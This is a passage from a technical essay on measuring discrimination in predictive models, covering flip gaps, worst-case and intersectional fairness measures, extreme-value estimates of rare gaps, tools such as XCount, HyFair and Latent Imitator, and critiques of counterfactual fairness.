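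They tried this on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021, from four individual models and an ensemble that combined forecasts. They labelled a county "White" if the non-Hispanic White share of its population was above the national figure of just under 60%, which gave 2,494 White counties and 648 "Non-White" ones. The error distributions differed significantly between the two groups for all five models. The ensemble's forecasts were on average 10% too low in White counties and 6% too low in Non-White ones. The Johns Hopkins model's forecasts were much less consistent in Non-White counties, where the standard deviation of the errors was 112%, compared with 59% in White counties.

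The same model's kurtosis was 940 in White counties and 1,550 in Non-White ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kurtosis depends largely on a few extreme errors, so even 44,000 forecasts weren't enough to distinguish a real difference in the tails from chance. With that many forecasts, however, even a very small difference in the mean can be significant. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't measure how unfair a system is.

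They also call a system fair if the first test finds no difference, which is too generous. Model A changes the predictions of five women out of 50,000, far too few for the test to detect. Model C's result would depend on whether people from the area really wait ten minutes longer. If they do, the addition makes the predictions more accurate, and the model can satisfy error parity despite its five-minute disparity.

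Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, mainly test whether the groups' average predictions are equal. They calculate how far one would have to shift people's features, without changing anyone's group, to make the averages match. For a linear model, their formula for the squared distance simplifies to

T = p₀p₁Δ² / ‖ρ‖²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the data, Δ is the difference between their mean predictions, and ‖ρ‖ is the length of the vector of coefficients. If the area is Model C's only input, T = 0.5 × 0.5 × 25/100 = 0.0625, which is a distance of 0.25. This corresponds to lowering the share of women in the area from 70% to 45% and raising the share of men from 20% to 45%. The test then checks whether T is larger than chance would explain, given the sample size. In simulations, it took 2.7 seconds on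 average, compared with 36 for a test based on shuffling labels, and it raised fewer false alarms. The shuffling test was slightly better at detecting real differences in small samples.

One of their case studies is a real example of a model like C. They trained six regression models to predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students, on a scale from 0 to 20, and removed gender from the inputs. D for gender was therefore zero in every model. In the subject of Portuguese, the average predicted grades of girls and boys still differed significantly in all six models, and five of them predicted grades 0.25 to 0.38 points higher for girls. No difference was significant in maths. The whole disparity in Portuguese is a composition effect, so no flip test could have found it.

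The test cannot show whether a disparity is unfair, because it compares predictions without using actual grades. Girls may simply have done better in Portuguese. A statistically significant disparity can also be small. The sixth model favoured boys in Portuguese by only 0.07 points, and this difference was significant, while a difference of 0.17 points in maths was not.

### What averages can hide

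The largest gap is still worth finding because, as Perera and colleagues argue, a biased prediction can harm patients "regardless of the number of patients affected". They consider minimising extreme deviations as important as avoiding systemic bias, but they don't claim that D can replace a measure of overall bias. Both measures are useful for Model A, where the average gap is only 0.0045 minutes but five women a year see a wait that is 45 minutes too long.

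Safety engineers use worst cases for the same reason. A bridge has to carry the heaviest load it will face, even if it holds up well on ordinary days. But engineers also usually estimate how often a dangerous load will occur, and they know what happens if the bridge fails. D is measured in minutes of predicted waiting time, so the largest gap isn't necessarily the most harmful. Raising a prediction from 10 minutes to 40 for someone with chest pain could matter far more than raising it from 100 to 145 for someone with a sprained wrist.

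Another argument for the maximum is that gaps in opposite directions can cancel when averaged. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that approves only Black men and White women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, so comparisons by race or by gender show no disparity, but changing anyone's race reverses the decision. The signed flip gaps are +1 for men and −1 for women, which average to zero, while D is 1.

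This example is an argument against signed averages. The average absolute flip gap and the share of decisions that change are both 1 here, so a tester could detect the problem without looking for a maximum. Only the first argument, about severe harm to a few people, specifically favours a measure of extremes, because taking absolute values does not increase Model A's average.

Flip tests can also expose discrimination that equal group averages hide, as with the lender who used different procedures for purple and green applicants. Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate form of this discrimination, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The firms may then use the poor results as an excuse for future discrimination.

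### Other measures called "worst-case"

Several group-fairness measures also take a maximum, but over groups or scores instead of individual inputs. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) divides people by every combination of sensitive attributes, calculates an ordinary fairness measure for each subgroup, and divides the lowest value by the highest. A ratio of 1 means all subgroups fare equally on that measure. For models with numerical outputs, the paper compares the distributions of predictions for every pair of subgroups and reports the largest divergence.

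In one test, a model predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Among those who did pass, it wrongly predicted failure for 0.6% of women and 1.7% of men. When students were grouped by both gender and race, the rate was 0.2% for Asian women, 1.5% for White men, 3.9% for Black women and 6.5% for Black men, so the ratio of lowest to highest was about 0.04. Women had a lower error rate than men overall, but Black women had a higher rate than White men. These are error rates among real people, though small subgroups can have extreme rates by chance.

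To account for size, Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate, and they require the product to stay below a limit for every subgroup in a chosen class. A similar weighting would shrink Model A's 45-minute gap to almost nothing, since only one patient in 20,000 is a woman in the rare situation. Kearns and colleagues restrict the class because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the "subgroup" of everyone it got wrong. Finding the worst subgroup is computationally hard in general, but they did it with standard learning methods on crime data with 18 protected attributes. Unfairness to subgroups seems to be common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which popular methods for making models fairer often equalised outcomes for each attribute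 separately but left substantial disparities between combinations of them.

Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, take the maximum over possible scores. If F₀(t) and F₁(t) are the shares of the two groups with a score of at most t, their measure is

max |F₀(t) − F₁(t)|,

over all values of t. This is the largest difference in approval rates that any choice of cut-off could produce. On census income data, a training method called FairMixup had the smallest difference in average scores between men and women, 3.9 percentage points, but at the worst cut-off the difference was 24.9 points. The researchers' own method had a larger average difference, 6.6 points, and a much smaller maximum, 11.5. As with the three hospital models, the ranking depends on the measure.

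This maximum can also mislead when many people have nearly the same score. If Model B predicted 30 minutes for every man and 32 for every woman, a cut-off of 31 minutes would separate them completely, and the measure would reach its highest possible value because of a two-minute difference. Jin and colleagues therefore replace the difference at each score with the smallest difference within ε of that score, and then take the maximum. In this example, an ε of one minute reduces the result to zero.

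The measure can also be large when D is zero. If everything else about the patients is equal, 80% of men but 30% of women get Model C's shorter prediction, a difference of 50 percentage points. A single unusual case also affects the measure much less. With 5,000 people in each group, replacing one person can change the result by at most 0.02 percentage points.

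## How can rare large gaps be measured without relying on one case?

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 patients at random from a hospital's records, flips a sensitive attribute for each, and sorts the absolute flip gaps. In this invented example, the 990 smallest gaps run from 0 to 8 minutes, and the other ten are 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22, 31 and 48 minutes. The largest gap comes from a single patient. Three simple statistics draw on more of the tail:

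- The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of the gaps do not exceed, here 8 minutes.
- The share above a threshold of 10 minutes is eight in 1,000, or 0.8%.
- The mean of the worst 1% is 190/10 = 19 minutes. Financial analysts call this the conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

The table shows how they change if the worst patient's gap is 98 minutes instead of 48. It also gives their values for two of the invented emergency departments from the previous section. Model A has a gap of 45 minutes for one patient in 10,000, and Model B has a gap of two minutes for everyone.

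| | The 1,000 patients | Same, with a worst gap of 98 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap (minutes) | 48 | 98 | 45 | 2 |
| 99th percentile (minutes) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Share above 10 minutes | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Mean of the worst 1% (minutes) | 19 | 24 | 0.45 | 2 |

The percentile and the share don't depend on how bad the worst cases are. CVaR does, but one patient can only move it a little. All three also depend on a cut-off the tester chooses. At the 1% level, Model B looks worse than Model A on CVaR, because 99 of every 100 patients in Model A's worst 1% have no gap at all. But at the 0.01% level, Model A's CVaR is 45 minutes. A tester who doesn't know how rare the problem is should report several levels.

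Measuring rare gaps also requires large samples. Eight gaps above 10 minutes in 1,000 patients are consistent with a true share between about 0.4% and 1.6%. Even if there were none in 1,000 patients, the true share could be as high as 0.3%, which is 300 patients a year in a department with 100,000 visits.

These statistics describe a population only if the gaps come from random draws, not from a search. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* reports how often three search strategies produced discriminatory inputs on the same census-income network. The rate was 67% for a random walk, 53% for simulated annealing, and 30% for a version of simulated annealing that moves between similar people. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck. Since only the search strategy changed, the differences in these rates come from the searches.

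### Estimating gaps rarer than the sample

A sample of 1,000 patients can't show directly what happens to one patient in 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers a way to extrapolate. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain the version that works with values above a threshold u. Under mild conditions, if u is high enough, the amounts by which values exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. The probability that such an excess is larger than x is

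(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential tail e^(−x/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavier tail with no upper limit, and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at u − σ/ξ.

From these numbers one can calculate a return level, the gap that should appear about once in m uses of the model. If ζ is the share of gaps above the threshold, the return level is

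u + (σ/ξ)((mζ)^ξ − 1),

or u + σ ln(mζ) when ξ is zero.

In the example, the threshold u is 8 minutes, ζ is 1%, and the ten largest gaps exceed u by 11 minutes on average. The mean excess in this distribution is σ/(1 − ξ), so choosing the shape ξ also fixes the scale σ. Here are the return levels, in minutes, for three possible shapes.

| Shape ξ | Once in 1,000 patients | Once in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 |
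|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 | 48 | 57 |
| 0 | 33 | 59 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 34 | 75 | 139 |

The shape parameter ξ hardly affects the estimate for a gap that appears once in 1,000 patients, which is about the rarest gap the sample can show. For a gap that appears once in 100,000, the estimate ranges from 57 to 139 minutes depending on ξ. Ten excesses are too few to show which row is right. The standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.3 here, based on the usual large-sample formula (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of excesses.

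The tester could lower the threshold to get more excesses, but would then be fitting the tail to ordinary gaps. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold. One useful check is to refit at several thresholds and see whether the estimated shape stays roughly constant, because if the distribution fits above one threshold, it also fits above every higher one with the same shape.

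### The census example

Monjezi and colleagues use extreme value theory to compare groups, and call the result extreme counterfactual discrimination. They keep the sign of each gap. A positive gap means that the person would have had a better chance of the favourable outcome as a member of the other group. For each group they proceed as follows:

1. Compute the signed gap for everyone in the group.
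2. Test whether the largest gaps suit the method. If they don't, add synthetic people and test again, for up to 20 minutes.
3. Set the threshold so that 50 gaps lie above it, and fit a location, a scale and a shape to those 50.
4. Subtract the privileged group's location from the other group's. They count a difference above 0.05 as discrimination in the tail.

The main example is a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. These results come from changing a person's race from white to Black or the reverse.

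| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 25,658 | 3,076 |
| Average signed gap | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Threshold | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Location | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Scale | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Shape | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Return level, 500 uses | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Return level, 1,000 uses | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Return level, 2,000 uses | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The averages differ by 0.07, and the expected extremes differ by 0.13. Entering a white person as Black lowers the predicted probability of a high income by four percentage points on average, and entering a Black person as white raises it by three. The 0.07 is the sum of these two changes, so it counts the effect of the race field twice, once in each direction. The average effect is three or four points.

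The return levels are easier to interpret. Among 1,000 Black people, we should expect about one whose predicted probability would rise by at least 42 percentage points if the race field were changed to "white". For white people, the corresponding rise from changing the field to "Black" is 14 points. The chance that at least one person in 1,000 exceeds the 1,000-use level is about 63%, so a return level is not a worst-case guarantee, although Monjezi and colleagues describe it as one.

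The return level for 1,000 uses is the 99.9th percentile of the gaps. With 25,658 white people, the tester could have read it from the sorted list, at about the 26th-largest gap. For the 3,076 Black people, it would be the third-largest gap, which is much noisier, so fitting a curve to the top 50 helps more. Extreme value theory is necessary only for gaps so rare that fewer than one would be expected among the people tested.

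### Do the fitted tails hold up?

Monjezi and colleagues say that they fit a generalised extreme value distribution, which normally describes the maximum of each block of observations, such as the highest rainfall of each year. A generalised Pareto distribution is the right choice for values above a threshold, and the published numbers suggest that they used it but misnamed it. The Pareto formula with the white group's threshold, scale and shape gives return levels of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, exactly as published, and for the Black group it comes within 0.03 of the published values. With the white group's parameters, the extreme value formula would give 0.31 at 1,000 uses.

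The comparison of locations has a more serious weakness. The paper describes the location as the mean of the extreme distribution, which is consistent with its figures (0.12 + 0.03/1.08 ≈ 0.15). The location is therefore close to the mean of the 50 largest gaps, a form of CVaR. But 50 people are 0.2% of the white group and 1.6% of the Black group, so the comparison covers a much larger share of the Black group. In this example, that understates the difference. The fitted tail puts the mean for the top 0.2% of Black people at about 0.42, which would make the difference 0.27, twice the published figure, although that 0.2% is only about six people.

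Unequal group sizes could make two groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose groups of 25,658 and 3,076 have the same exponential tail with a scale of 0.03. The top 50 in the larger group will be further out in the tail, so their mean will be higher by 0.03 × ln(25,658/3,076), or about 0.06. This is more than the 0.05 that counts as discrimination. Comparing the same top percentage of each group would avoid the problem.

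The test in step 2 is also doubtful. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart, 2011) applies this to the amounts by which values exceed a threshold. The coefficient is 1 at every threshold for an exponential tail, higher for a heavier tail, and lower for a tail with an upper limit. Monjezi and colleagues accept a sample if the coefficient for its k largest gaps is below 1 + 1/(4k) for every k from 10 to 50.

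As printed, though, their algorithm uses the raw gaps without subtracting the threshold. In the hospital example, the ten largest gaps exceed the 8-minute threshold by a mean of 11 minutes, with a standard deviation of 11.5. The coefficient of variation is therefore 1.05, which narrowly fails the limit of 1.025 for k = 10. The raw gaps have the same standard deviation but a mean of 19, so their coefficient is 0.61 and they pass easily. If the researchers' code follows the printed algorithm, passing is weak evidence about the shape of the tail.

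Even with the excesses, a fixed limit near 1 would often reject good samples, because the coefficient varies by about 0.14 from sample to sample with 50 excesses from a truly exponential tail. Retesting after each addition of synthetic people also makes a chance pass more likely, although only the small credit and heart-disease datasets needed such additions.

A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so its tail must end. This rules out a positive shape in the far tail, but a fit to 50 gaps can still produce one. Of the 80 groups in the study, 62 had a negative shape, 14 had a shape near zero and four had a positive one. Monjezi and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is valid for the 76 groups (95%) with a negative or near-zero shape. For the 62 with a negative shape, they consider it valid for an unlimited number of uses.

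With 50 excesses, however, the standard error of a shape near −0.08 is about 0.13. We therefore can't use the census data to distinguish a tail with an upper limit from an exponential one. The fitted upper limit for Black people is 0.20 + 0.08/0.08 = 1.20, which is uninformative because it is higher than any possible gap.

Logistic regression, one of the four model types in the study, requires no extrapolation. Flipping the attribute adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds, so the largest possible gap is tanh(β/4), which occurs when the predicted probability is near one half. If β is 0.5, nobody's gap can exceed 0.124. Many people may be close to this limit, which probably explains why the fitted shape was below −0.5 in 17 of the 20 logistic-regression groups. The usual standard errors don't apply to shapes that low.

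### Forty cases, and what repairs do to the tail

Monjezi and colleagues repeated the comparison with four types of model on each of ten combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Tail discrimination exceeded 0.05 in 19 of the 40 cases, and average discrimination exceeded it in ten. In 13 cases, the tail difference was significantly larger than the average one. For example, a neural network trained to predict reoffending had an average difference of 0.02 between white people and others but a tail difference of 0.11.

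More cases pass 0.05 in the tail, as expected, because extreme gaps are larger than average ones and differ more from each other. The unequal slices also make the count of 19 less certain. Still, the individual cases show that a small average difference can coexist with a large difference in the tail.

The researchers also report that CVaR missed significant discrimination in 18 of the 40 cases. Their location is nearly the mean of the 50 largest gaps, so a CVaR over the same 50 gaps would give almost the same answer. The disagreement must therefore come from a different cut-off or from applying CVaR to a different quantity, rather than from a general failing of CVaR.

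The experiments on repairing models are more informative. The researchers applied four methods designed to reduce average bias. Exponentiated gradient balances accuracy against a fairness constraint during training, and Fair-SMOTE adds synthetic examples to balance the training data. MAAT combines a model trained for fairness with one trained for accuracy, and STEALTH makes predictions with a surrogate model. The researchers measured average bias with the average odds difference, which compares the groups' rates of correct and incorrect favourable predictions.

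| Method | Average bias fell (of 40 cases) | Tail discrimination fell (of 40) | Mean average bias afterwards | Mean tail discrimination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | 19 | 15 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| STEALTH | 14 | 31 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| MAAT | 6 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 4 | 9 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Exponentiated gradient did best on average bias but worst in the tail. Across the four methods, average bias improved or stayed the same in 63% of cases, while discrimination in the tail increased in 35%. STEALTH made the tail worse in only 10% of cases, so a method that targets average bias doesn't have to worsen the tail this often.

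The side effect can be large. In the census network, exponentiated gradient cut the average odds difference from 0.05 to 0.02 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, but the location rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for white people and from 0.28 to 0.77 for Black people. After the repair, changing only the race field almost reversed the model's predictions for some white and some Black people.

The difference between the two locations went from 0.13 to −0.07, so the main measure moved closer to zero even though the gaps became very large. Anyone who uses this method should report each group's extremes as well as the difference between them.

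Some of the increase may come from a change in the type of output. Exponentiated gradient gives partly random outputs, so the researchers averaged 100 of them per query, and this average may vary more than a single network's score. The published return levels for white people after the repair also don't fit the other parameters well. At 2,000 uses, the Pareto formula gives about 0.84 but the paper reports 0.95, though both are far above the original 0.16.

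Monjezi and colleagues then built ECD-Fair, a repair method that targets the tail. It tries different training settings for an hour, looking for those that give the smallest tail difference between groups at an acceptable accuracy. In the 20 cases with neural networks or logistic regression, ECD-Fair reduced tail discrimination in 18 and average bias in nine. MiniMax-Fairness, an existing method that reduces the error of the worst-off group, reduced tail discrimination in ten. STEALTH, which doesn't target the tail, did so in 16.

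ECD-Fair had an advantage because the evaluation used the same quantity it was minimising. The difference can also be small when both groups have large gaps, as the exponentiated-gradient example shows. Minimising each group's CVaR directly would guard against that.

### Counting the regions that contain a large gap

A tester who has the model file for an ensemble of decision trees can estimate, without sampling any people, how much of the input space has large gaps. Earlier verifiers find a single sensitive pair, which Naik and colleagues argue doesn't necessarily capture how sensitive a model is. Their tool, XCount, estimates the number of regions that contain a large gap.

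The regions are the cells between the trees' thresholds, as in the earlier two-tree example. A region is sensitive if changing only the sensitive fields can move an input to another region whose output differs by more than a margin G. In the paper's small example, two trees use one sensitive field with thresholds at 3 and 4 and one ordinary field with thresholds at 2 and 3, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 regions. With a margin of 80, only two of them are sensitive. Their outputs are −15 and 70, and they differ only in whether the sensitive field is below 3.

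Large ensembles have too many regions to list, so XCount works on two ranges of the sensitive field at a time. It removes the branches that neither range can reach and builds a compact diagram of the difference between the two outputs. It can then use the diagram to count the regions where this difference exceeds the margin.

The same region may appear in several comparisons, so adding the counts could count it more than once. XCount keeps a random sample of the sensitive regions, removes repeats, and halves the sampling rate whenever the sample gets too large. If it ends with 600 regions at a rate of one in eight, it estimates 4,800. Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate falls within a chosen percentage of the true count with a chosen probability. They use 10% and 90% in their experiments.

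The researchers tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. XCount finished 1,552 problems, and the best competing tool finished 721. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. Large ensembles remain difficult, since XCount finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. The experiments measure speed and accuracy but provide little evidence about fairness, because the researchers mostly chose the "sensitive" fields at random and some of the datasets contain images.

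A separate study on census data suggests that the count does distinguish between models. Naik and colleagues trained ensembles with increasingly strong regularisation, a penalty that discourages trees from fitting quirks of the training data. Accuracy barely changed, but the number of sensitive regions tended to fall as the penalty grew. If some extreme pairs come from small leaves, as may be the case in the hospital forests, stronger regularisation could remove them with little loss of accuracy.

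XCount counts regions of the input space, so it gives a region with thousands of applicants the same weight as a region with none. The researchers suggest that a regulator might allow a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, but that 1% could contain a large share of the actual applicants or none of them.

The total also depends on where the thresholds lie, since an extra threshold can split one region into two without changing any prediction. The researchers therefore used the combined thresholds of all the models they compared in the regularisation study. Their main experiments let the sensitive field cross only one threshold at a time. This is enough for a yes/no field, but for age it compares only neighbouring age ranges and can miss a large gap between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

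### From extreme cases to the conditions behind them

HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, searches for the person whose outputs form the most clusters when only protected attributes change. It treats outputs as distinct if they differ by more than 0.05. On one census network, it found an average of 2,245 discriminatory inputs in four hours. The highest number of distinct outputs for any person was 19, and fewer than four of the 2,245 inputs reached it. If the 19 outputs fall into different twentieths of the probability scale, that person's flip gap is above 0.85.

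These few inputs can't show how common the problem is, but HyFair uses them to find where it occurs. It generates 5,000 variations on the extreme cases, labels the 5% with the most distinct outputs, and trains a decision tree to separate them from the rest. For the same network, one description from the tree covers unmarried people who work between 39 and 64 hours a week in certain kinds of job, come from one of several listed countries, and have capital gains of at most $11,000. An auditor could count the real applicants who meet these conditions and measure their flip gaps to estimate how common the problem is in that group.

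The researchers used the descriptions in two ways to reduce discrimination. In the first, the model refused to answer when an input met the conditions. On another census network, this cut the number of discriminatory inputs the search found from 2,623 to 209, though somebody still has to decide the cases the model refuses. In the second, they retrained the model on the discriminatory inputs, which often reduced their number but made the worst case worse. On one bank-marketing network, the number found fell from 1,608 to 264, while the largest number of distinct outputs for one person rose from six to nine.

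## Are the extreme pairs realistic, and is changing one attribute the right comparison?

A developer who learns that a model has a 45-minute flip gap can raise two objections. The first is that no patient like this will ever arrive, so the gap harms nobody. The second is that a woman's record with the gender field changed to "male" may not describe her as she would have been if she were a man. More realistic test inputs can address the first objection, but the second would remain even if every input were a real patient's record.

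### How unrealistic pairs arise

A search that varies each field independently can produce a 19-year-old widowed pensioner. Each of these values is common, but hardly anyone has all of them. Changing a single attribute can also make a real person's record unrealistic. Census records include each person's relationship to the household, so changing only the sex of a married man produces a woman listed as a "husband".

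Searching for the maximum makes unrealistic inputs more likely to appear in the result. Suppose that one input in 1,000 in the test domain resembles a real person. If large gaps were equally common everywhere, the largest gap would occur at a realistic input in only about one of every 1,000 models searched. The true rate is probably lower, because models can behave erratically where they had no training data, as Hooker and Mentch showed for random forests.

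### Random data and generated data

One remedy for unrealistic test inputs is to draw them from a generator, a model that learns the patterns in a dataset and produces new records like it. Monjezi and colleagues compared two generators, CTGAN and TVAE, against random data in which each field's value is chosen independently. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network, which trains one network to produce records and another to tell them from real ones. TVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild it from them.

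The researchers then checked how well a simple classifier could separate the artificial records from the real ones. A higher score means the classifier had more trouble. These are the scores for six of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Random | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Bank marketing | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Credit-card default | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
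| Heart disease | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Student performance | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Medical expenditure, 2015 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

Random data were the easiest to detect in all nine datasets. They were also poor for training. A classifier trained on them lost between 0.13 and 0.76 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. With TVAE data, the loss was at most 0.09.

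The generators' quality varies a lot, though. CTGAN did well on the census data, which have 14 fields, but its medical records, which have 137, were nearly as easy to detect as random ones. The choice of measure matters too. On another measure of similarity in the same comparison, the random medical records, which the classifier could easily detect, scored 0.89 out of 1, about the same as the generated ones.

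All these scores describe typical generated records, and a search for the largest gap doesn't return a typical record. If a generator produces one absurd person in every 1,000, a million of its records will include about 1,000 absurd people, any of whom the search could return. A tester who uses a generator should still look at the pair with the largest gap.

### Searching inside a generator

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, built a black-box tool that uses a generator to steer the search as well as to supply the inputs. Their generator, CTGAN, turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a record. Small changes to the latent vector tend to change several fields together, in ways that fit the data. The tool works as follows:

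1. Draw a million latent vectors, turn each into a record, and ask the model under test for its decision.
2. Keep the records on which the model is confident, and fit a flat boundary in the latent space that separates approvals from rejections.
3. Move each latent vector z straight to this boundary in one step. If u is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, with length 1, and c is the boundary's offset, the new vector is z − (u·z + c)u.
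4. Try this point and one point on either side of it, since the flat boundary only approximates the model's real one.
5. Turn the vectors into records, change the sensitive attribute, and check whether the decision changes.

Xiao and colleagues compared Latent Imitator's results with those of six earlier tools, using a naturalness score that reflects how closely the distributions of single fields and the relationships between pairs of fields match the real data. Latent Imitator scored between 80% and 83% on every combination of dataset and attribute, and the other tools scored between 41% and 74%. For gender in the census data, the three gradient-based tools scored about 64%, and ExpGA, which uses a genetic algorithm, came last with 41%. Xiao and colleagues suspect that crossover and mutation caused ExpGA's low score. The genetic search for D uses both, so it may also produce unrealistic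 pairs.

More natural inputs also seem better for repairing models. Xiao and colleagues retrained a census-income network on the same number of generated inputs from each tool. Before retraining, changing race altered the decision for 16.3% of the people in the original dataset. Retraining lowered this to 16.0% with inputs from ExpGA, 13.1% with inputs from NeuronFair (a gradient-based tool), and 8.6% with inputs from Latent Imitator.

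Latent Imitator depends on a good generator and a flat boundary that fits the model's decisions. On the German Credit data, which has only 600 records, the boundary matched a neural network's decisions much less closely than on the larger datasets. Like EIDIG, Latent Imitator searches for changed decisions near the boundary, so it can miss the largest gaps. A tester who wants D could instead run a genetic search over latent vectors, with the flip gap as the fitness. Latent Imitator can also still produce a female "husband", because its last step changes only the sensitive field.

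### Staying close to the records

For tree ensembles, a solver can look for pairs that resemble the data. Varshney and colleagues tried two ways. In one, the solver looks for the most probable pair whose outputs fall on opposite sides of 0.5, each at least a chosen distance from it. The method estimates a record's probability by multiplying the shares of real records that have each of its values, as if the fields were independent.

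This can't rule out a widowed 19-year-old, because it multiplies the separate frequencies of each attribute. If 2% of people are 19 and 3% are widowed, the product is 0.06%, however few 19-year-olds are widowed. The researchers' other method finds boxes in the input space that contain no real records, such as "under 20 and widowed", and excludes them from the solver's search.

The average distance from the solver's pair to the nearest real record was 0.57 without either method. It fell to 0.26 with the probability method, 0.31 with the empty boxes and 0.17 with both. Using both moved the pair closer to the data in about 86% of cases and farther away in about 12%.

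Here too the output isn't D, because the solver maximises probability once the gap is large enough. A tester could raise the required gap step by step and record how far the best pair moves from the data. If a 10-minute gap exists close to real patients but a 40-minute gap exists only far from them, the tester learns much more than from the 40-minute figure alone.

### Who drops out of a realistic test

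Restricting the search to realistic inputs by forbidding boxes that contain no training records can exclude real people who are rare. The census dataset in these experiments has 32,561 training records. If none of them fall in a box, then at 95% confidence, up to about one person in 11,000 could still belong there. For a minority that makes up 1% of the records, or 326 people, a box with no records from that group could still contain almost 1% of its members.

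Generators have the same difficulty, because they have to learn what the minority looks like from 326 examples. If a generator got this group entirely wrong, the scores above would barely fall, because it could still be right about the other 99%. The model under test usually learned from the same records, so it is most likely to go wrong where the generator produces almost nobody.

Running the search once over realistic inputs and again over a wider range at least shows how much of the largest gap depends on unrealistic inputs.

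### The same person in another group

Now suppose the pairs are realistic. A bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000. A woman with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $24,000 scores $210,000, so the bank rejects her. The rule doesn't use gender, so changing the gender on her application makes no difference. But if women in this society earn less because of their gender, she might have had a higher salary as a man, and the bank might have approved her.

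To work out what would have happened, we need a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on the others. The equations here simplify a simulated example by Alvarez and Ruggieri, using their average effects:

salary = U₁ − 15,000·A

balance = U₂ + 0.3·salary − 1,200·A

A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else about the person. The calculation has three steps.

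1. Abduction: use the woman's record to find her U₁ and U₂. U₁ is 90,000 + 15,000 = 105,000, and U₂ is 24,000 − 27,000 + 1,200 = −1,800.
2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same U₁ and U₂. The salary becomes $105,000 and the balance becomes 31,500 − 1,800 = $29,700.

The score is now $253,500, so the bank would have approved her.

Kusner and colleagues made this comparison a definition of fairness in 2017. A model is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person has the same probability distribution in the actual world as in a world where the sensitive attribute had a different value and that change had carried through to everything it affects. The bank's rule fails this test, although all its flip gaps are zero. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a flip as changing the attribute with "all else equal", and a counterfactual as also changing whatever needs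 to change with it.

### The argument against flipping one field

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann published an influential criticism of the all-else-equal comparison in 2019. As Alvarez and Ruggieri present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most tests for discrimination treat a person's group as a separate attribute that one can change while everything else about the person stays the same.
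2. Race and gender are social constructs. Societies have used them to divide people, and this has shaped the opportunities of many generations.
3. Apparently neutral facts such as salary and savings therefore partly reflect what it means to belong to a group.
4. A man and a woman with the same salary are then not alike in the way the test assumes, so comparing them leaves out part of the effect of gender.

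Alvarez and Ruggieri use effort as an example of the last step. If a woman has to work harder than a man to reach a salary of $90,000, it is unfair to compare her with a man who earns $90,000 without adjusting for her extra effort.

Counterfactual fairness seems to answer this criticism, because the salary changes along with gender. But in 2020 Hu and Kohler-Hausmann objected to the causal model itself. A model with an arrow from sex to salary assumes that sex exists separately from its effects and produces them. In their view, many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status. If earning less is partly what being a woman means in a given society, no choice of equations will let us first change a person's sex and then calculate what follows.

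Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raised a related doubt about the counterfactual statements. To decide whether "she would have got the loan if she had been a man" is true, we have to know what being a man consists of and which imagined situation to consider. They argued that social categories often can't be manipulated in this way. There may then be no clear answer, even if a computer can produce one.

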